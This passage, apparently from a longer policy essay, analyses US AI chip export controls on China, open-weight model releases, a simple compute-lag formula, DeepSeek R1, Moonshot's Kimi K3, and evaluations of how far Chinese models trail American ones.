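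A senior engineer at Zhipu made a similar argument about China's own releases in an interview with Cheung and Wang. He said that most people who download a leading Chinese model can't deploy it on a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that can, the United States, already has better models. The argument works well for threats that depend on scale, but less well for a group that needs only a single copy to break into a bank.

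### Ways around the running limit

Releasing a model's weights also lets its developer reach foreign customers without using its own chips. Once Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, companies abroad could host the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this would "unlock all that extra compute capacity" in which others had invested. It doesn't help the PLA much, since a foreign host is unsuitable for classified work.

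Chinese-made chips are more useful for running models than for training them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that the Chinese company SiliconFlow demonstrated R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips a few weeks after DeepSeek released it, and that a later DeepSeek model worked with Huawei and Cambricon chips from the day of its release. Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often to run models but seldom for the main stage of training large ones. This makes sense because a weak or unreliable chip can serve a few users by itself, but in a large training run it can hold up thousands of other chips.

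If Epoch is right, US controls restrict China's capacity to run models less than its capacity to train them. Domestic chip supply is still limited. Liang has said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. According to Tech Buzz China Insider, DeepSeek has tied further large price cuts for one of its models to Huawei delivering more of its newest systems.

A released model can itself reduce the need for chips. Tech Buzz China Insider also cites DeepSeek's figure that V4 needs 73 per cent fewer operations per token than V3.2, so the same chips could produce nearly four times as many tokens if arithmetic were the only limit. Downloading a model does not directly supply the capacity to run it, but a country that switched to a more efficient model could run more copies on the chips it already has.

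### Military uses that need few chips

For many purposes the military doesn't need many copies of a frontier model, although the comparison so far has assumed that it does. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, where it could analyse live video and help with navigation and targeting after the drone lost contact with its base. The Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both examples come from the Reuters review.

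The PLA has good reason to want small models, since a drone can't carry a rack of H100s, and Cheung describes "lightweight" models for frontline use as one of its priorities. The chip controls never did much to prevent these uses. A comment BIS received on its 2022 rule made a similar point about Chinese weapons, most of which use older chips.

This is a problem for the capability reading. If the controls were meant to keep AI out of Chinese weapons, they were already failing to block much of it before anyone published a frontier model. And if a small model is good enough for a weapon, publishing a much better one adds little, since a language model that can prove theorems does not improve a program that recognises ships.

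A released frontier model could still indirectly improve a drone that would never run it, because a small model can learn from a large one. Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military researchers were trying to capture the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to teach than the right answers. A developer that keeps its weights private can, at least in principle, detect and stop this. Anthropic says it does not sell access to its model Claude in China and monitors for violations, although researchers at the North University of China still obtained training data from one of its models. Once weights are published, the developer cannot monitor this use.

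On the assumptions used above, a police agency would need about 460 H100s for the 40-billion-weight model to read a billion messages a day, each 100 tokens long. A shortage of chips therefore probably wouldn't prevent mass surveillance of text by a state that made it a priority. Analysing video from millions of cameras would take far more chips.

Cyber attacks are harder to classify. Breaking into one network may take only a few copies of a good model, while finding flaws in thousands of programs takes many. The House committees describe breaches of several large South Korean banks within days of one another in September and October 2026. Citing public reports, they say the attacker used an openly available Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This suggests that an attacker can do serious damage without a national supply of chips, though we can't tell from it how much the model contributed.

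### The strongest open models are now Chinese

The four-step argument also assumes that an American company publishes something better than China already has. That was a fair assumption when ChatBIT's developers chose Meta's Llama. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama and its design, but by early 2025 China's best work no longer depended on American-trained models. The models requested in the PLA's purchasing notices are all Chinese, which fits this history.

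By late 2026 open weights were flowing mainly out of China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had calculated in *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that Inkling 2 Small, an American model, would become the highest-scoring open model from outside China once its developer released the weights. It was small and scored about as well as a cheaper Google model, so the open competition outside China can't have been very strong.

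Usage figures are consistent with this, but they are weaker evidence. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told Bloomberg that Chinese open models account for more than 60 per cent of the AI tokens consumed in the United States, according to *美超六成AI词元用在中国开源AI模型 美国寻求自研替代方案* (2026). Nobody can easily check that number, because companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers don't have to report their usage. High usage may also just reflect low prices.

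An American release therefore adds to China's capabilities only where the new model is better than the best one China already has. Suppose the best Chinese model is three months behind the frontier. An American release six months behind wouldn't change China's general level of capability, but one level with the frontier would advance it by about three months. These are averages, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at something in particular, such as biology or running on a small device. China's best model may also be closed, since ByteDance keeps its Doubao models private and Alibaba has held back its strongest Qwen. An American release would then have to be better than that closed model, not just the best open Chinese one.

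This could change quickly. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western companies released open models within a single week in autumn 2026. An American laboratory could publish its best closed model at any time. On the capability reading, that release would supply what the controls are meant to withhold.

Chinese developers' open releases also make it harder to deny capabilities by restricting American models. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu built and released its model despite being on the Entity List.

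Other restricted countries, such as Iran and Russia, can download everything that Moonshot and Zhipu publish, but not the models that Chinese companies keep private. A released American model that is better than every published Chinese model but worse than a closed Chinese one would therefore add to Iran's capabilities but not to China's, though Iran would probably have fewer chips to run it on than China.

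The gap between the models China has and those it publishes may also grow. China's Ministry of Commerce has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed letting companies publish basic models freely but requiring a security review for frontier ones. If Beijing adopts such rules, other restricted states will depend more on what American companies choose to publish.

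## Why would training capacity matter if the latest models can be downloaded?

A downloaded model stays as it was on the day its developer finished it. Suppose China installs the best American open-weight model in January 2027, and by January 2028 American companies have trained two better ones and published neither. China can still do everything it could do a year earlier, but it is a year further behind. On the capacity reading, Washington would restrict chips even if excellent models were free, because it wants to slow China's development of models that don't exist yet.

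Models become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, today's largest training run will be a fifth the size of next year's largest and a twenty-fifth the size of the largest the year after.

Developing a successor also takes much more computing than one large training run. DeepSeek's training cost of about $5 million, widely reported in early 2025, left out the computing for hundreds of earlier experiments, as Allen told a House committee. Published weights don't show which ideas failed, and a lab needs chips to test its own new ideas.

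Any company can also stop publishing its models. A country that relies on American releases depends on a few companies with good commercial reasons to keep their next models private, and on a government that could order them to do so.

### Amodei, Chhabra and Anthropic's two scenarios

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the best-known defence of this view, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1. Amodei (2025) argued that R1 made the controls more important, although many people took it as proof that a clever lab could do without large numbers of chips. Developers constantly find ways to get more out of the same computation, which he said will typically "shift the curve" (quoted in Willison, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, explained that this doesn't reduce the need for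 chips, because developers elsewhere would adopt DeepSeek's techniques and use them to build bigger models on the same budgets. The side with more chips therefore stays ahead when everyone can copy an efficiency gain.

Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought making it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Because AI can help make better AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*).

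Tarun Chhabra, who had explained Sullivan's policy at Brookings in 2022, later became Anthropic's head of national security. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He named energy, talent and compute as the resources that decide who leads. China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024 and produces far more science and engineering graduates, and Washington can do little about either. But Chhabra said China "meaningfully lags only on compute", which is where American policy can have an effect. He asked for "as large of a lead as possible", Sullivan's phrase, and advised against selling H200-class chips. Six days after his testimony, Trump announced that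 Nvidia could sell them.

In the first scenario of Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), the United States enforces its controls and stops Chinese companies from copying its models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and China has no models comparable to that year's best until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent enough American chips to stay within a few months of the American models. China then gains the advantage by deploying slightly weaker models faster across its economy and armed forces.

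Anthropic also gives an example of how a lead can help. In April 2026 it let selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software before others had anything similar, and Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as their 2025 monthly average. Zhipu had reportedly caught up at building exploits by September, but even a lead of a few months can be useful.

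But the first scenario holds only if nobody publishes the leading American models. If one company published its leading model in 2028, China would not have to wait until 2029 for similar capabilities, however few chips it had.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the export controls. It sells access to closed models, which compete with cheap Chinese open-weight ones, and it needs the same scarce chips that Chinese companies want to buy. Axios (2026) reports critics' view that the safety campaigns of Anthropic and OpenAI could entrench their market position. In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal". Anthropic has also turned away some business by refusing to serve firms with majority Chinese ownership, and Chhabra held much the same view of technology controls when he worked for the government.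 Both facts make it less likely that the company invented the argument to suit its business, but its commercial interest is still a good reason to check the argument's steps, especially the 12-to-24-month figure.

### A model of the lag

A short calculation shows how a shortage of chips turns into a delay. Suppose that the leader's largest training run grows *g*-fold every year, and that the follower's largest run is always *r* times smaller. The follower's run today is then as large as the leader's was *L* years ago, where *g* to the power *L* equals *r*. Solving for the lag gives

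L = ln r ÷ ln g.

If the leader's training compute grows fourfold each year, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute (*r* = 4) is one year behind, and a follower with a sixteenth (*r* = 16) is two years behind. Each doubling of the ratio adds half a year to the lag, which is the time the leader's training compute takes to double.

Suppose someone publishes a model six months behind the frontier. Both followers can download it, so both are six months behind, whatever their compute. If this is the last such release, the downloaded model falls another month behind every month. The follower with a quarter of the compute is back at its old lag of 12 months after half a year. The follower with a sixteenth returns to its old lag of 24 months after a year and a half.

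The release of a downloadable model helps a follower more, and for longer, if the follower has fewer chips. Tighter export controls therefore increase how much the follower gains from a good release.

The calculation is also a problem for the capacity reading, because *r* has no effect on the lag as long as models six months behind the frontier keep being released. In that case, the United States could halve China's compute without putting China's best model any further behind. If releases came twice a year, the lag would vary between 6 and 12 months, but it would still be the same for both followers. Defending the capacity reading therefore requires either a reason to expect that releases will stop or fall further behind, or a reason to care about something other than the lag, such as how many copies each side can run.

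The model rests on several assumptions:

- Capability depends only on the size of the training run, so both sides have equally good methods. If the leader keeps better methods secret, the real lag is longer.
- Both sides devote the same share of their chips to their largest run. A country that spreads its chips over ten competing labs will do worse than its national total suggests.
- The compute ratio and the growth rate stay constant.

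The growth rate is the easiest of these to check. At Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold a year, the two followers would be about 10 and 21 months behind instead of 12 and 24. But the rate may fall, because part of the growth has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so without that increase, growth would drop to roughly 3.6-fold a year. The leading labs have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once that share is large, the labs' growth will depend more directly on total chip production. Sales of new computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the followers would be about 18 and 36 months behind.

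A slowdown thus makes the lag longer in months, but this is not much of a gain for the leader. The follower's training runs are still smaller by the same factor, and the frontier just takes longer to grow by that factor.

Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is at least consistent with this formula, though Anthropic does not use it. If compute grows fivefold a year, a lead of that length requires 5 to 25 times as much compute. The paper cites one study's estimate that with stronger controls the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, which under the formula gives a lag of about 18 months.

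### What a lab can do with downloaded weights

In the model, the follower uses the downloaded weights, but its own training continues as before. In practice, a lab would also use them to help develop its next model, in at least three ways.

A lab that can download the latest models can stop spending chips on repeating what others have done and use them for new work. If catching up took half its compute, downloading the models would double the compute it has for new work. With compute growing fivefold a year, that would shorten its lag by about five months.

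The lab could also start from the downloaded weights and train them further, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the published model took 10²⁶ operations and was six months behind the frontier when it came out. A year after the release, the largest training runs will be about 11 times as large as the one that produced it. Even if all of the earlier computation carried over, which is optimistic for a bigger or differently built model, it would supply only about 9 per cent of what the lab needs to match those runs.

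A lab can train its next model on the downloaded model's answers, which is called distillation, as PLA researchers did with answers from GPT-3.5. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies already do this with closed American models by opening large numbers of fraudulent accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that in September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other firms of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

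A lab that distills a model with published weights needs no accounts, and it can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more informative than the text alone. Chhabra, a leading advocate of the capacity reading, described distillation as a way for Chinese labs to "compensate for their deficit in compute", which implies that finished models can partly replace chips. But the lab still needs chips to generate the answers and to train on them. A model that only imitates another will seldom be much better than the original, so distillation is more useful for approaching the frontier than for passing it.

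A strong model can help with **research** by writing the code for an experiment, suggesting the next one and finding out why a training run failed. Anthropic lists this use of American models among the reasons that Chinese labs have stayed close. It may become the most important of the three, because it improves as the models do. But the experiments still need chips, so a lab with few chips would soon have more ideas than it could test, even if it had many excellent AI researchers.

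All three effects can go into the same formula. If a download makes the follower's chips *k* times as productive in developing the next model, the lag becomes

L = ln(r ÷ k) ÷ ln g.

With fivefold annual growth and a compute ratio of 12, the lag without a download is between 18 and 19 months. It falls to 13 months if the download doubles the value of the follower's chips, and to 10 months if it triples that value. To remove the lag, the download would have to make each chip twelve times as productive. Nobody has measured *k*, which should be the follower's gain relative to the leader's, because American labs can use the same published model as well as better, unpublished ones of their own.

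Publishing a model therefore adds to the other side's training capacity. A release of this kind could easily save a lab several months. But the release works by making the lab's existing chips more productive, so it helps most in a country with a good supply of chips and does nothing for training capacity in a country with none.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The controls themselves could also lower the compute ratio. Jensen Huang argued in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that forcing Nvidia out of China "accelerated their chip industry" and made Chinese AI developers concentrate on domestic hardware. In prepared remarks for Congress in December, he also repeated Sacks's warning about leaving the Chinese market to Huawei, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

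Huang also told Patel that China already has all the compute it needs. He said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" that is abundant in China, and that China has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Patel replied that any additional compute lets a lab train a better model or run more copies, so he wasn't assuming a threshold.

Patel's argument is stronger than Huang's if the frontier keeps moving. A country with enough chips to train the best model of April 2026 may not have enough to train the best model of April 2028, when the largest runs will be 25 times larger at the current rate of growth. In the same interview, Huang said that the United States has 100 times as much compute as anywhere else. If he were right, China would have reached his threshold and still be nearly three years behind by the formula.

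Huang's claim about the chip industry is harder to dismiss. He told the Associated Press, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, and it has since lost its lead there to Chinese competitors. *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026) reports that Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, has also said American restrictions strengthened China's chip industry. Both men have something to gain from saying so. Huang wants to sell chips in China, and Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, wrote that he was "doubtless talking his agenda and book". Xu presumably wants Washington to lift the restrictions.

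Anthropic replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls, and that Chinese chipmakers are still far behind. The paper also observes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media. (The state newspaper *Global Times* did so again on 2 December 2026 in *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss*.) Executives of Chinese AI companies mostly complain that they can't get enough chips. One at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

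Washington's ban on chip sales gives Huawei customers, but its ban on sales of chipmaking machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. Huang's argument applies to the chip ban, and it would be much stronger if the machine ban didn't exist.

The second ban has had gaps, though. Goujon and colleagues described in early 2025 how SMIC makes fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing each wafer several times, a slow method that produces many faulty chips. The *Financial Times* had reported that the share of usable chips on SMIC's line for Huawei's Ascend had risen from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. Goujon and colleagues wrote that if the aim was to buy time, that time "could be evaporating" as SMIC gained practice. The toolmakers argued that if they withdrew their engineers, Chinese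 firms would hire local ones and become self-reliant.

Rhodium Group has since compared the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese firms can use, including rented chips abroad, in two December 2026 scenarios. In one, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the other, Washington enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The table gives Rhodium's estimated ratios and the lags calculated from them using the formula above.

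| Policy and year | Chinese chip production | Compute ratio | Lag at 5× growth | Lag at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access, 2027 | | 7 | 15 months | 25 months |
| Managed access, 2030 | weak | 5 | 12 months | 21 months |
| Managed access, 2030 | strong | 3 | 8 months | 14 months |
| Strict controls, 2027 | | 12 | 19 months | 33 months |
| Strict controls, 2030 | weak | 17 | 21 months | 37 months |
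| Strict controls, 2030 | strong | 5 | 12 months | 21 months |

If Chinese chip production develops the same way under both policies, strict controls always give the United States the larger lead. Huang would object that strict controls would make Chinese production strong, while access to American chips would keep it weak. If he is completely right, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under both policies, but the United States will have had a larger lead in 2027 under strict controls.

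That result is surprisingly good for the controls, given that the comparison assumes Huang's main point is right. But it doesn't refute him, because the comparison stops in 2030. After that, China would probably keep closing the gap if it had a strong chip industry, but might not if it still depended on American suppliers. Whether strict controls are worth it therefore depends on whether the next few years matter more than the ones that follow. When Patel raised this with Huang, referring to "these few critical years", Huang asked which years he meant.

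Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. Huang agrees, and thinks most progress in AI has come from better algorithms. Scarcity probably does encourage this work, but Anthropic points out that labs find better algorithms by running experiments, so the side with more chips can test more ideas. When a Chinese lab publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did, American labs can use them too.

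### Is there anything to win?

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, rejects the assumption that makes a few years seem so important. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he argues that Washington has come to believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will gain a "Decisive Strategic Advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. He considers both the timing and the effect speculative, and he thinks American policy has ignored the damage caused by acting on this belief. He estimates the disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars, and he also includes China's retaliatory limits on rare earths in the damage.

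Triolo's more serious worry is war. Nobody will know exactly when a lab has crossed the threshold, so each government may fear that the other is about to. It might then strike the other's data centres with missiles or cyber attacks. The best American chips are made in Taiwan, and Triolo thinks Beijing could decide to act against the island if it believed that American companies were close to winning.

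The belief he describes is common in Washington. Senator Tim Scott opened the hearing with Huang on 3 December 2026 by saying, "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Anthropic's paper is more careful, saying that "race" gives the false impression of a finish line and that it expects a continuing contest. But a few pages earlier, it says the United States may be able to "lock in" its lead if it acts soon, which sounds more final.

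The two sides also disagree about safety. Triolo thinks that trying to hold China back rules out an international agreement on dangerous AI, and he notes that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Anthropic believes that close competition makes companies cut corners, and that Beijing will be more willing to talk when the American lead is large. Neither has much evidence, since the United States has never had the lead Anthropic wants. Triolo's argument would still apply if the controls worked perfectly, which makes it more troubling for their supporters than the claim that the controls don't work.

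Denying training capacity can make sense even if no country would win the AI race decisively. A government would have enough reason to protect its lead if it only wanted six months to repair its software before an opponent could attack it. But the case for accepting major downsides now is much stronger if AI systems soon start to build their own successors, and Anthropic's camp and Huang's are divided over that possibility.

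If artificial researchers sped up progress equally on both sides, from fivefold to 25-fold a year (counting better methods as extra computing power), the lag would shrink. By the formula, a compute ratio of 12 would give a lag of about nine months instead of about 19. Twice as much progress would happen each month, so a nine-month lead would matter more than it does today, but the gap between what the two sides' models can do would stay the same.

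For a short lead to become decisive, the leader has to improve faster than the follower. If the leader improves 25-fold a year because it has the best automated researchers and the chips to run them, while the follower improves fivefold, the ratio of 12 between them grows to 60 after one year and 300 after two. Amodei's "durable advantage" requires something like this. It may not happen, because the leader may run out of easy improvements first, its experiments may take as long as before however clever the researchers are, or its methods may leak to the follower.

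The model itself could leak too. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion of Amodei's 2025 essay on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that China could steal the first such models almost immediately. Another replied that even then it "probably wouldn't have enough inference compute to compete". The same reply applies to a model that its developer publishes. In either case, both countries would have the same artificial researchers, but with 12 times as many chips, the United States could run 12 times as many of them and give each the same amount of computing for its experiments.

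## Have the controls worked, and by which measure?

How to measure the controls' success depends on what they are meant to do. People who think they should deny China capabilities will look at the lag between the best American model and the best Chinese one. If the goal is instead to limit training capacity, they will look at the ratio of American to Chinese compute and at whether Chinese labs can keep pace over several generations of models.

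As of late 2026, whether the controls have worked depends on the measure. Most measurements put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the leading American ones, a small gap after four years of licensing. But the United States probably has at least five times as much computing power as Chinese companies can use. Two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, have shaped most of the argument about which measure matters.

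### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning step by step. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. The cost attracted even more attention than the performance. DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about eight weeks. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, that comes to

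2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a later account that puts the computing for R1's extra reasoning stage at only about $294,000.

The run was that small. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of 10²⁶. But the $5.576 million figure understates what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. It leaves out the earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips, which at a rough $30,000 each would have cost about $60 million. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had also bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls took effect.

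R1 showed that the controls had clearly failed if their purpose was to deny China existing capabilities. A Chinese company had matched one of the best American models within months and then released its own model for free.

R1 is weaker evidence about China's capacity to train new models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the 2022 rule allowed and which remained legal to sell to China until October 2023. Its success is evidence that the 2022 rule had a gap, as BIS had already concluded. A better test is whether DeepSeek could repeat that success once frontier training runs had become much larger. Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, and US government evaluators put it about eight months behind the frontier. The four-month and eight-month estimates come from different methods, so DeepSeek may have slipped by less than they suggest. Within three months of V4's release, another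 Chinese company had a stronger model.

Investors took R1 as a sign that AI would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Goujon and colleagues described Washington's policy as swinging within a week from "extreme confidence", when BIS published the AI Diffusion Framework, to "creeping self-doubt". Brookings concluded that the controls had reached their limits, while Amodei wanted them tightened. Much of the disagreement was about how to measure success. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but argued that this comparison "misses the bigger picture" of the American lead in total compute.

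### Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. On Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. On one test of office work, only Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. R1 had been famous for its low price, but K3 was not cheap, at $15 per million output tokens.

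A week later, the British and American governments' testing centres published a less favourable assessment of Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could produce working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two most reliable models.

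The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what they could do at most, and they described their own results as preliminary. Still, the gap is too wide to blame on that. If the purpose of the controls is to keep dangerous cyber capabilities from China, K3 was a much smaller failure than its coding scores suggested. (Zhipu's newest model had reportedly ended that comfort by September.)

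Less is certain about the chips. The US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems, which Washington bars from China, and rented more computing power from foreign clouds, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Chinese financing filings also describe Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). *Alibaba Bankrolled Kimi K3 With 20,000 Nvidia Chips*, an anonymous article, cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba for about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

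If those 20,000 chips were about as fast as H100s and all of them worked on one training run for three months, at 40 per cent of full speed, they would have performed

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about twenty times the compute used to train V3, but roughly an eighth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used for Grok 4, an American model from 2025. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

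Moonshot also says that changes in K3's design made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, according to Tom's Hardware.

People again drew opposite conclusions. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder reported that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind flagged this line and argued that the whole Western consensus rests on the assumption that computing power determines capability. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China "has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

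Zvi was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*. A preliminary, unofficial calculation put K3's score on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, about where one would expect a model of its size to be.

If the controls are meant to deny China the capacity to train new models, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement more than of a flawed idea. If the US government's account is right, Moonshot got close to the frontier partly by using chips it wasn't supposed to have. Semafor relayed a report that Moonshot was also seeking more of Nvidia's advanced chips for its next model, which it probably wouldn't do if it could manage without them. American officials seem to have drawn the same lesson. By August, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

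### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most carefully documented estimate of the lag comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing centre, which belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations, in which a statistician uses all the answers to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

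p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and drew a trend line through the best American models. In April 2026, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose ability the trend line had passed about eight months earlier. V4 scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times V4's odds.

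DeepSeek's V4 matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. CAISI's estimate of eight months is better because CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, and two of them were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained for those two. CAISI's published methods and scores give little reason to distrust its results, although the department that enforces the controls also employs the examiners, and Lutnick was quick to cite their results on Kimi K3 as proof of American leadership.

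Other evaluators have found shorter lags, especially more recently:

| Evaluator | Date in 2026 | Models and field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general benchmarks | 93 days |

The British institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its estimates the lag has shrunk. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) adds that the lag was longer on the institute's simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own, than on 70 narrower tests.

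News reports often give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 per cent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These numbers mean little by themselves, because models get similar scores on easy tests. V4 scored 96 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics contests, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on a hard, unpublished programming test.

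The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. A backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and a forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Evaluators measure the backward-looking gap. Supporters of the capacity reading are making a prediction about the forward-looking gap, which will be longer if Chinese labs' supply of chips stops growing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecasts a forward-looking gap of up to nine months. A three-month lag in December 2026 does not refute this forecast, because the November rule on rented chips was then only weeks old.

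### How much computing power does each side have?

Nobody publishes a count of China's AI chips, so researchers must estimate it. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI estimated the number at one of the largest Chinese sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite photographs and counted the cooling units on and around the buildings. The size of a building's cooling equipment shows roughly how much heat its computers give off, and therefore how much power they use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts.

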